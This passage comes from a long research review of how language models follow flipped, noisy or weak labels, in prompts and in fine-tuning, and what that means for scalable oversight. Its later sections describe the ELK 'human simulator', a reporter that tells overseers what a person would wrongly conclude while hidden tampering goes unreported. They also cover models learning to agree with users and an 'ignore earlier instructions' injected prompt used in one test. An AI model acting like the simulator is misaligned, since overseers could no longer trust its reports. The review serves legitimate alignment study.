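Shi and colleagues tried to explain the effect of size with models simple enough to analyze exactly. The first has a single layer with one attention head and no feed-forward block. It learns to predict numeric labels, each a weighted sum of the input's features, with weights that change from task to task. Its size, *r*, is the number of directions in which it can compare inputs. Inputs vary a lot along some directions, perhaps the difference between "positive" and "negative", and only a little along others, such as the difference between "even" and "just".

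They prove that the best small model uses only the directions that vary most, while a larger one also uses minor ones. Now suppose that the task depends only on the major directions, and that each label in the prompt contains an independent random error with variance σ². With *M* demonstrations, the additional error of a larger model with *r′* directions over a smaller one with *r* is approximately

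(*r′* − *r*)/*M* × (*S* + σ²),

where *S* is the strength of the true signal. Every further direction gives chance patterns in the demonstrations another way to affect the answer. With *r* = 4, *r′* = 12, *M* = 16 and *S* = 1, the larger model's additional error is 0.5 with perfect labels and 1.0 when σ² = 1. If the task does depend on minor directions, the larger model has an advantage that can outweigh this cost.

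The second model has two layers and several heads, and its labels depend on a combination of two hidden features. Size here means the number of heads. The result is similar: the smaller model uses only the important features, while the larger one uses all the features, so irrelevant variation in the inputs affects its answer more.

This plausibly explains why random labels harm larger models more, but not why larger models follow flipped ones. Shi and colleagues treat a growing share of flipped labels as growing noise, which is reasonable up to 50%, but labels that are all flipped contain no noise. In the first model, the prediction is proportional to the labels, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction exactly, whatever the value of *r*. Small and large models would follow flipped labels equally well, because neither has a prior in favour of the ordinary task.

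The formula also implies that the larger model's disadvantage shrinks as demonstrations are added, since *M* is in the denominator. Kossen and colleagues, however, found that random labels did more damage in longer prompts. This suggests that real models do something other than average out noise, although the comparison is not exact because purely random labels contain no true signal for the noise to obscure.

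Gao and Gao found a possible explanation that involves the prior. In models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from one family, they examined certain attention heads in the late layers that work against the most recent label in the prompt. These heads also reduced the influence of word meaning, and did so more strongly in the models that came closer to following flipped labels. This is a correlation across a few model sizes, so the stronger reduction may not be why those models came closer.

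### Testing the explanations on identical labels

The Bayesian account can explain the basic result with identical labels if one of the possible tasks is "always answer 'cat'". If four of the eight demonstrations describe dogs and the rate of slips is again one in ten, the eight labels are 9⁴, or 6,561, times as likely under that task as under ordinary classification. Constant answers are also common in ordinary lists, so this task may have a higher prior than reversed sentiment. That could be why eight identical labels affected small models so consistently, while eight flipped ones left most of Krishna Kumar's small models near or above 50%. But the scores are not directly comparable, because Liu tested only items on which "cat" was wrong. A model that always answers "cat" gets 0% on those items, but 50% on a balanced test.

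The effect of a label's position is harder for the Bayesian account to explain. Liu found that adding one demonstration with the other label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it was placed last, but had no effect when it was placed first. The simple Bayesian calculation gives a label the same weight in any position. Attention heads that favour recent labels explain Liu's result better.

Liu's main argument against the Bayesian account uses nonsense labels. When the demonstration labels were drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models gave those five words 42 to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that varied nonsense fits no coherent task, so a Bayesian learner should fall back on meaningful answers. However, "reply with one of these code words" is itself a task that is easy to infer. The low figure for "dog" also doesn't show that the labels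 suppressed it. In a version of the task with four animals, the models gave the right word a probability of at most 0.2% with no demonstrations, because many other continuations are possible without them.

Liu's alternative is that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) identifies a weakness in explanations of this type, since a model that answers only by copying labels from the prompt must fail whenever the right label is missing. Liu's own figures show that this does not always happen. When the demonstrations included cats, birds and fish but never the label "dog", Pythia-1B classified only 1% of dogs correctly, but Llama-3.2-1B classified 44% correctly and Qwen3-8B 46%. The Llama and Qwen models often gave a label they had not seen in the prompt, as a model would if it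 had inferred the task "name the animal".

Liu also argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian account describes the final probabilities, not the order of the steps that produce them. A model that follows flipped labels has to recognise a review as favourable before it can answer "negative", so we should expect some trace of the ordinary answer along the way.

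The first model of Shi and colleagues does not predict the collapse in accuracy to between 0 and 12%. It multiplies each input by its label and averages the products. Because the inputs average zero, the products nearly cancel when all the labels are identical, leaving a prediction close to zero with a random sign. If positive predictions meant "dog" and negative ones meant "cat", the model would be right about half the time.

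### What a hidden right answer would mean for oversight

If the reviewers who label code as safe or dangerous keep missing the same flaw and put their labels in a prompt, the model may call a flawed program "safe" although its middle layers favoured "dangerous". A supervisor who could read those layers would know to recheck that program, even without knowing the correct answer. Because the critical layers were nearly the same across datasets, the supervisor might choose a layer using tasks with known answers, then use it on tasks without them. Halawi and colleagues also tested prompts with an inserted instruction to ignore earlier instructions and output "NONE". On these prompts, GPT-NeoX gave more accurate answers when stopped after layer 20 than when all its layers ran.

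If a model has the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one, a poor score after flawed demonstrations would not show that it is incapable of the task. An evaluator who assumed so would underestimate the model.

But a disagreement between layers does not show which answer the user wants. The middle layers might also point to "safe" for a coding habit that the reviewers had deliberately forbidden. Switching off the copying heads does not show which answer the user wants either, and in GPT-J it closed less than half of the gap. Reading the layers requires access to the model's internal numbers, which outside users of leading commercial models do not have.

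The method also depends on the right answer being readable from the model's layers. This is most likely when the task is familiar and the label words have their usual meaning, which is when a supervisor needs the least help. Fine-tuning on wrong labels could make it less likely, because fine-tuning changes those layers.

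## Training and prompting strong models with a weak model's labels

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much a strong model learns a weaker model's mistakes when it is fine-tuned on the weaker model's labels. They also put the weak model's labels into prompts as demonstrations, so their results can be compared with the experiments on flipped labels.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

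The set-up uses a small language model in place of a fallible human. For a language task it has four steps:

1. The experimenters split a dataset in half and fine-tune the small model on the first half, with correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the second half. Its labels are probabilities, so a statement might get "70% likely to be true".
3. The experimenters fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
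4. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy, called the *strong ceiling*, is an estimate of the best the student could have done.

All the language models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest. For tasks with two labels, the team replaced each model's last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that predicts which of the two labels applies.

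The main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

An experiment with images shows how the measure works. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6% of photographs correctly. The student was a much newer network called DINO, which had learned from images without any labels. Burns and colleagues left DINO unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. With AlexNet's labels it reached 64.2%, and with correct labels 74.9%, so

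PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%.

A smaller version of DINO reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was 57.8%. The less accurate student therefore had the higher PGR. PGR is also unstable when the gap is small. One extra point of accuracy would add about 5 points to the larger student's PGR and 14 to the smaller one's.

### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

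The 22 language datasets covered areas such as sentiment, ethics and common sense. Burns and colleagues turned each into a task with two equally common labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Students were more accurate than their supervisors in almost every pairing. PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and it rose with the size of the supervisor and of the student. The largest students often had a PGR above 50%, though with the smallest supervisor the median was about 25%.

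In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game and had to find the best next move. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student grew. The pre-training data had included chess games, so the models could already solve some puzzles, and some students did worse after fine-tuning on puzzles than before it. PGR does not measure this loss, because its baseline is the supervisor's accuracy rather than the student's accuracy before fine-tuning.

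The third task was *reward modelling*, predicting which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. This task was the closest to the practical problem, because developers use such predictions to train assistants, and it gave the worst results. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models more capable than people.

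Experiments with open models have had similar results. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), students fine-tuned on labels from GPT-2 or a small Qwen model had a positive PGR on all three question-answering datasets. Learning human preferences from weak labels has remained hard. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on preference data and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

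More elaborate methods do far better. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 on the same problem within five days, although one of their best ideas brought no clear gain when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports results close to the ceiling on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess after filtering out labels that were probably wrong. The low scores for preferences therefore reflect a weakness of plain fine-tuning and do not show how much a student can learn from weak labels.

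### How much of the supervisor the student copies

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor and still copy many of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often student and supervisor gave the same answer to a test item. This *agreement* was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, for all three kinds of task and all model sizes. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, so agreement above that level means the two share some wrong answers.

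With two labels, the relation between agreement and accuracy is simple. Let *w* be the supervisor's accuracy, *c* the student's rate of agreement where the supervisor is right, and *m* its rate of agreement where the supervisor is wrong. A student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right, so

agreement = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*m*

accuracy = *wc* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *m*).

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items, and the student agrees with it on 95% of those and on 70% of the rest. Per 100 items, the student repeats 21 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, corrects the other nine, and adds 3.5 of its own. Its accuracy is therefore 75.5%, which is 5.5 points higher than the supervisor's. It agrees with the supervisor on 87.5% of items, well above the supervisor's accuracy.

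The quantity *m* resembles *f*, the share of items on which a model follows flipped labels, but it overstates copying because two models may both get a question wrong just because it is hard, even if neither has learned from the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the set-up with open models and found that the student's gain depends partly on how well its knowledge and the supervisor's complement each other. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows theoretically that the best supervisor for one student need not be the best for another.

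Students' accuracy during training gives better evidence of copying. On the preference data, where each example appeared only once, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then became less accurate well before they had seen all the data. Memorising repeated examples cannot explain this decline, so the students must have been learning the supervisor's pattern of errors. Burns and colleagues calculated that stopping training when the student was most accurate on the correct labels would have raised PGR by about 5 points for preferences and 15 points for the language tasks. A real supervisor could not choose this moment because it would not have the correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the weak labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

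More labels can therefore make a student worse. With unlimited data, a student able to fit the supervisor's labels exactly would copy the supervisor perfectly, and PGR would be zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which one language model learned from another's outputs. Adding examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

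Most surprisingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to fit whatever labels they receive. The difference was greatest on items the supervisor had got wrong. Agreement also fell as students got larger in chess and on the preference data. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model has trouble fitting a smaller model's errors from a limited amount of data, and their experiments with artificial errors are consistent with this. A larger student also starts with a better prior about the task, so the supervisor's mistakes conflict with more of what it has already learned.

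This trend may not carry over to human supervisors. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including its mistakes, but from little that would help them predict a small language model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what a person would say, and so may easily copy a person's errors.

### Five weakly labelled examples in a prompt

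Burns and colleagues also asked whether the strong model needed fine-tuning. They used seven of the language tasks, covering science questions, reading comprehension, social situations and ethics. Each prompt began with a short description of the task, followed by five labelled examples. For science questions, the description included an instruction to reply 1 if the proposed answer was correct and 0 if it was not.

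When the labels were correct, most of the models did poorly with such prompts. But accuracy rose sharply in the largest models, and on many tasks they did about as well with five examples as after fine-tuning. They also did much better than small models when the prompt contained the description and no examples.

The team then replaced the correct labels with the weak supervisor's. Accuracy fell, but it fell less when the supervisor was stronger. Small students did far worse with these prompts than after fine-tuning on weak labels. The difference shrank as the students grew, and the largest did at least as well with the prompts as after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning generally remained better only when the team added a *confidence loss*, a change to the training that increases the student's confidence in its own answers.

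So five weak labels could bring out as much of a very large model's ability as fine-tuning on thousands. The model may not have learned the task from those five labels, because the description had already specified it. Five labels also give a model little chance of finding a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, five of its labels contain 1.5 mistakes on average, and most of the five are wrong in only about 16% of prompts.

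The labels still had some influence, since the prompted students' accuracy depended on the supervisor. But Burns and colleagues measured agreement with the supervisor's mistakes only in fine-tuned students, so the prompted students' loss of accuracy could come from copied mistakes or from general confusion.

They doubt that the prompting results are a good guide to future models, because GPT-4's training data very probably included simple science questions like the ones in the test, with answers written by people. A short prompt may be enough to bring out knowledge that a model has seen written down. Future models may have abilities that go beyond anything in human writing, and a prompt may not bring those out so easily. They call this concern *pretraining leakage*. It applies to fine-tuning as well, but they conjecture that it inflates the prompting results more. The image experiment avoids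 the problem because DINO had never seen a label, and the student still recovered 41.5% of the gap. But DINO can't be prompted, so the experiment tests only the training side of the comparison.

### Later tests of prompting

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, repeated the five-example test on science questions with smaller open models. A Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised a base model with 7 billion. They also tried giving the supervisor background notes that the stronger model had written for each question.

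| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, fine-tuned | Student, five examples | Student, five examples with confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 67.6% | 82.6% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| With notes | 74.9% | 84.8% | 82.1% | 84.3% |

Prompting came within one to three points of fine-tuning, and adding confidence scores to the prompt narrowed or closed the difference. These scores give the student some of the information that the fine-tuned students in the OpenAI experiments got from labels given as probabilities. But the prompt with scores also included a warning that the labels might be wrong, which may have caused some of the improvement. Most of the differences between the two prompts are also small, given that each accuracy was measured on about 2,000 test items and has a margin of error of nearly two points.

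The better supervisor was 7.3 points more accurate, but it raised the student's accuracy with the plain prompt by only 0.2 points. This small gain is less surprising because the average number of wrong labels among the five examples fell only from 1.6 to 1.3. Choosing examples that resembled the question helped slightly more, raising accuracy from 81.9% to 82.7%. Sang and colleagues did not include a prompt with correct labels in this comparison, so it does not show how much the wrong labels lowered accuracy.

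The difference between prompting and fine-tuning is larger when the student has to write out a solution. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters as the student on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, the supervisor was Gemma-2b, which solved only a quarter of the test problems. They either fine-tuned the student on all 7,000 of the supervisor's solutions or put four randomly chosen ones in the prompt. They later ran a similar comparison with Llama-3 models on OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems.

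| | GSM8K | OlympicArena |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 25.2% | 11.8% |
| Student, fine-tuned on all weak solutions | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Student, four weak solutions in the prompt | 56.5% | 8.6% |

On GSM8K, prompting the student with four weak solutions gave almost twice the accuracy of fine-tuning it on 7,000. Yang and colleagues report a PGR of 8.3% for fine-tuning, which implies a ceiling of about 72%, so prompting recovered about 67% of the gap. The student got at most 18.4% without examples, so the weak solutions did help. If the four were typical of Gemma-2b's work, about three had wrong answers. Presumably they showed the student how to set out a solution, much as demonstrations with invalid reasoning did for GPT-3's successors, and the student did the mathematics itself.

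Copied mistakes explain only part of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the student on only the weak solutions that reached the right answer, which a real supervisor could not have picked out. The student then scored 46.4%, closing 17 points of the 27-point gap. The rest may reflect the smaller amount of data or the supervisor's way of reasoning, which fine-tuning also teaches. Carefully selecting the examples also helped the prompted student, whose score rose to 64.1% with four selected weak solutions.

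The form of the supervision also affects fine-tuning. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compared training DeepSeek models on solutions with written steps and training them on bare answers. Students trained on written steps scored higher than their supervisors, by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Students trained on bare answers scored lower than their supervisors on both. Written steps may help because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct work for the student to learn from, which a bare wrong answer does not.

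On OlympicArena, the prompted student solved 27 of the 313 test problems, while its supervisor solved 37. The dataset appeared after Llama-3 was released, so this is what one would expect if prompting works mainly on familiar tasks. But the student could also have done worse because OlympicArena is much harder than GSM8K, or because the student was a base model and the supervisor was instruction-tuned. A difference of ten problems is also too small to show whether familiarity matters. In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, Yang and colleagues found that prompting already brought out most of what Llama-3 could do, and that fine-tuning added little or did harm. This agrees with what the OpenAI team saw in its largest models.

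Prompting can also improve weak labels before fine-tuning. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), the strong model is shown several of the weak model's answers as demonstrations, writes its own answer to each training question, and is then fine-tuned on these new answers. When the task was to learn a persona, training directly on the weak answers made the strong model's statements substantially less accurate, and worse weak answers caused a larger drop. Training on the new answers largely avoided this loss. On mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo trained directly on a weak model's answers did not outperform that weak model, for any of the three tested. For GPT-4o-mini, training on the new answers worked better than direct training, but the gains were limited.

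Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, give a mathematical reason why some error should remain. They assume that the strong model infers from the demonstrations which of several possible tasks it faces, as in the Bayesian account of in-context learning. The weak examples shift its estimate towards the right task but generally leave some probability on others, because the form of the bias in the weak labels is unknown. Under these assumptions, the strong model's new labels differ from the ideal ones no matter how many questions it relabels.

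### Why flipped labels and weak labels give different results

Within a model family, larger models follow flipped labels in prompts more often but copy a weak supervisor's mistakes less often. The experiments behind these findings differ in several ways.

| | Flipped labels in a prompt | Weak labels in a prompt | Weak labels in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong labels | up to 100% | about a third in the test on science questions | usually a minority |
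| Pattern of wrong labels | the same swap every time | mistakes where the supervisor lacks skill | mistakes where the supervisor lacks skill |
| Labelled examples | often 8 to 32 | 4 or 5 | thousands |
| Effect on weights | none | none | changes them |

The share of wrong labels determines which rule the labels support on balance. In the earlier sum of prior strength *p* and demonstration strength *d*, flipped labels give *p* − *d*, while mostly right labels give *p* plus some part of *d*. Larger models have a larger *d*, so they should move away from the true answer when the labels are flipped and towards it when the labels are mostly right, even if they treat labels the same way in both cases. Bodner found that with plausible wrong labels on 10% of the pool of examples, the decision model Jev still did 8.1 points better with examples than without.

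The share of wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, because most of Gemma-2b's solutions were wrong and four of them still helped Llama-2. Those mistakes followed no common rule, whereas swapping two labels is a very simple rule. A weak supervisor's mistakes fall between these cases. They have a pattern, since the supervisor tends to fail on the same kinds of question, but a model would need many examples to find it. Students see thousands of examples in fine-tuning and begin to learn the pattern, as the loss of accuracy during training shows. The pattern of errors also matters when the share is constant. When 30% of the pool was mislabelled, Jev lost 7.0 points with plausible wrong labels and 3.9 with random ones.

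The difference between *prompts and weights* is the least likely of the three to explain the contrast, because it seems to work in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning made models more resistant to wrong labels, a student fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's labels should do better than one prompted with them. But the largest GPT-4 models did about as well or better with the prompt, and Llama-2 did far better with it on GSM8K.

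Even so, these comparisons mix the effect of changing the weights with the effect of seeing more labels, since the prompts held four or five examples and the training sets held thousands. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give students of several sizes the same few hundred weak labels, once in a prompt and once as fine-tuning data, and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each student repeats. The prompting tests by Burns, Sang, Yang and their colleagues compared overall accuracy but did not count repeated mistakes.

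## Which supervisor errors a strong model copies

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can teach a student very different things if, for example, one makes random errors and the other always misreads sarcasm. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same and changing only which items it got wrong. Students mostly did not copy random errors, but they did copy errors that followed a pattern they could detect.

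### Same accuracy, different errors

The simplest of these experiments involved no fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues ran science questions through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family, recorded the list of numbers it produced for each question, and trained linear probes on those numbers. The supervisor probe used only the first part of the list, and the student probe used all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. After training on about 13,000 of the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the supervisor's errors.

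The team then made a second set of labels by flipping correct ones at random until the set matched the supervisor's accuracy. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the team added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor's original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

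The training loss explains the difference. Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong. A student that always favours the true answer does best by giving it a probability of 70%, and its average loss is then

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

A student that can also predict which labels are wrong can reduce its loss to zero. If the errors are random, it can do this only by memorising individual examples. If the supervisor is wrong on the longest 30% of inputs, the student only has to learn a cut-off for length. Training therefore rewards the student for learning the errors whenever it can find a rule for them.

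A probe has no earlier answer of its own to set against the labels, unlike a language model. Burns and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned language models on six sets of labels, all equally accurate. One set came from a real weak supervisor. In the other five, the team started from correct labels and flipped them

- at random,
- on the longest inputs,
- on the shortest inputs,
- on the items where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or
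- on the items where it was most confident and right.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between the six sets. Students learned errors on the longest inputs much faster than they learned the weak supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. The confidence loss reduced how much students copied the weak supervisor's errors.

Other experiments confirm that models can learn past many random errors, though not without limit. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped sentiment labels at random in the training data of three models:

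| Labels flipped | Labels still correct | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 70% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 60% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

In all but one case, the model was more accurate than its labels. Llama-2 scored slightly higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so differences of a point or more may be due to chance. The paper also cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an earlier language model, performed well with artificial label errors but much worse with realistic ones that depended on the input.

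Real errors often follow simple features of the input. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that weak supervisors, and the data they label, often have biases linked to demographic groups or to how the data was collected. A student could learn such a bias as easily as a rule about length.

### The supervisor's verdict in the prompt

Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case by making the supervisor's errors trivial to predict. They added text to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's label for that item, "correct" or "incorrect", as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" They then fine-tuned the student on the supervisor's labels as before. The student could fit the labels by copying them from the prompt, without considering the question.

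The average PGR fell to 0.002, with a margin of 0.003, from about 0.2 on the same tasks without the sentence. The confidence loss had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the ordinary tasks, but with the sentence it gave an average of only 0.046. Results with this loss varied widely between tasks, and on several the students still did clearly better than their supervisor.

The five weakly labelled examples that GPT-4 had used so well gave the supervisor's answers to other questions, and the student had not been trained to agree with them. Here the prompt gave the supervisor's answer to the question itself, and fine-tuning rewarded the student for repeating it. The near-zero PGR therefore shows what happens when copying takes no effort. A student that had to work out the supervisor's answer for itself might copy less.

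### The human simulator

The worry behind these tests predates them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. To predict that picture, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

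The developers could train a part of the system, which they call the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would supply the training answers in situations simple enough for them to understand. Two different reporters could fit those answers. A *direct translator* reports what the system has inferred about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. They agree as long as people understand what is happening. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

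Even perfect training labels do not distinguish the translator from the simulator, and a single human mistake favours the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces it. If people are wrong on 1% of the training questions, the translator's average loss is at least 0.056, while a perfect simulator's is zero. This small advantage may not outweigh the difficulty of learning to simulate a person, so which one the model learns depends on how easily it can predict what the supervisor will say.

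Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe this trade-off in terms of simplicity. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. If a model's earlier training has given it a clear concept of the right answer, following that concept may be simpler than fitting the supervisor's scattered mistakes. But when one simple habit, such as agreeing with the user, accounts for many of the supervisor's ratings, the model can easily learn that habit as a rule.

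Human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to learn than the small models' mistakes were for GPT-4, because models trained on human writing have already learned to predict what people will say. Burns and colleagues call this difference between their experiments and future human supervision *imitation saliency*, and warn that it may have made their results look too good. They also cite earlier experiments in which neural networks were surprisingly poor at fitting one another's predictions, even when they had the capacity.

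A student model can learn to ignore errors that are close to random, such as a reviewer clicking the wrong button. Mistakes that many reviewers share, such as missing the same subtle flaw in code, are more dangerous because the student may copy them. More labels from the same kind of reviewer would help with the random errors but would also give the student more examples of the shared mistakes.

A student that copies mistakes in its answers may still represent the right answer internally. Burns and colleagues compared how well a linear probe could find the right answer before and after fine-tuning on weak labels. A probe trained on correct labels was right on 72% of items before fine-tuning and 78% after. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on partly wrong labels therefore made the right answers easier for a probe to find. But the probe needed correct labels,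 and the averages do not show how well it did on the items the supervisor got wrong.

A model can sometimes separate a supervisor's bias from the task if the prompt describes the bias. Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check a user's answers to one-digit additions. A simulated evaluator gave 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. With an ordinary prompt, the trained model accepted wrong answers in 47.9% of problems, about as often as before training. When the training prompts stated the evaluator's suggestibility and the test prompt set it to zero, the model accepted wrong answers in 21.6% of problems. But in three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn the distinction. The method also requires developers to know their own bias, and they won't know it if all the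 reviewers miss the same flaw.

### Wrong labels that support each other

The pattern of errors matters in prompts too. Bodner tested commercial classification services using a pool of labelled examples. For each new text, the candidates for the prompt were the 20 most similar texts in the pool, and in most tasks the prompt showed at most three per label. Some errors in the pool were uniform, meaning that any wrong class was equally likely. Others were plausible, meaning that Bodner chose the wrong label from the three classes most similar to the true one.

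With 30% of the labels wrong, Jev 1.13 lost 3.9 points when the errors were uniform and 7.0 when they were plausible. On the two datasets tested with half the labels wrong, it lost 10.2 points with uniform errors and 19.3 with plausible ones. The six other models lost an average of 12.6 points at 30% plausible errors, with losses ranging from 4.4 to 29.0.

Plausible errors probably do more damage partly because they are more likely to repeat the same wrong label. If two examples of the same class are both mislabeled in a task with 150 classes, their labels match one time in 149 when errors are uniform, and one time in three when the wrong labels come from the three nearest classes. A plausible error is also more likely to be an answer to which the model already gave some probability. Plausible errors caused a loss of 15.5 points on texts where Jev had given its first choice a probability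 of 0.5 to 0.8 without examples, and 5.3 points where that probability was higher.

Bodner compared deleting examples with mislabelling them, using 1,057 texts that each came with three correctly labelled examples. Bodner deleted examples in one version of the prompt, gave each a different wrong label in a second, and gave them all the same wrong label in a third. Averaged over the number of examples changed, the second version lowered the score by about 13 points more than the first, and the third by about 13 points more than the second. When Bodner changed all three examples, these differences grew to 27.6 and 20.2 points.

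Accuracy was therefore about 48 points lower with three examples that had the same wrong label than with no examples of that class. The number of correct examples left also mattered, since deleting the last one lowered accuracy by 10.1 points more than deleting the second.

Bodner tried to predict these losses with a formula much like the earlier sum of *p* and *d*. It takes the model's preference for each option when shown no examples and adds a count of the examples supporting that option, weighted by their similarity to the text. The formula predicted the direction of all three effects, but it gave a penalty of only 6.7 points for concentrating the wrong labels on one rival option, about half the actual penalty. Repeated wrong labels apparently have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

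These are classification services, so the results may not carry over to a chat model that writes its replies. Bodner tested one chat model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, on one dataset, where the task was to choose the right software tool. The model lost 11.7 points when 30% of the pool had plausible wrong labels, and it lost 10.2 points more when wrong labels pointed to one rival than when they were spread out. But Bodner read the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to lettered options, so even this test used it as a classifier.

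One service, Perplexity's Decider Flash, seems to have avoided whichever option its examples supported. On clauses from Scottish leases, it scored 98.9% without examples, 28.0% with three correctly labelled examples, and 96.9% when the same examples had wrong labels. Bodner could not explain this behaviour.

### Mistakes that supervisor and student share

A student can best correct a supervisor's mistake when its own prior favours the right answer. If both tend to make the same mistake, the label confirms the student's prior, and nothing in the training pushes the student towards a different answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested whether students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own.

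Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two accurate models agree on most items anyway. Goel and colleagues therefore corrected for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of items in a task with two labels. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of items. If they agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. Identical mistakes give a similarity of 1, and a negative value means they share fewer mistakes than chance would produce. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

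Goel and colleagues trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using the confidence loss. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the student gained more when its mistakes had been less similar to the supervisor's before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the supervisor and the student. After controlling for those differences, they found a correlation of −0.35, which corresponds to about an eighth of the remaining variation. They note that a correlation does not show that the difference in mistakes caused the gain. Testing that would require making a model's mistakes different without making it less capable.

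They next compared each student with a copy of the same model fine-tuned on correct labels. The student answered correctly 71.9% of the time where the supervisor was wrong and this copy was right, and 42.2% of the time where the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong. If the tasks have two labels, the student agreed with the supervisor on these examples more often when the supervisor was right (about 42%) than when it was wrong (about 28%), although the training labels did not indicate which ones were correct.

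Some of the 42.2% may be due to luck, so Goel and colleagues' claim that it can come only from knowledge the supervisor passed on is too strong. The copy's mistakes are probably concentrated on difficult items, where a second training run might give different answers by chance. A student that guessed on such items would be right half the time.

If a supervisor does pass on knowledge, the usual ceiling for weak-to-strong training is too low, since a student could in principle combine what both models know. The averages over all the runs show how much difference this makes:

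| | Average accuracy |
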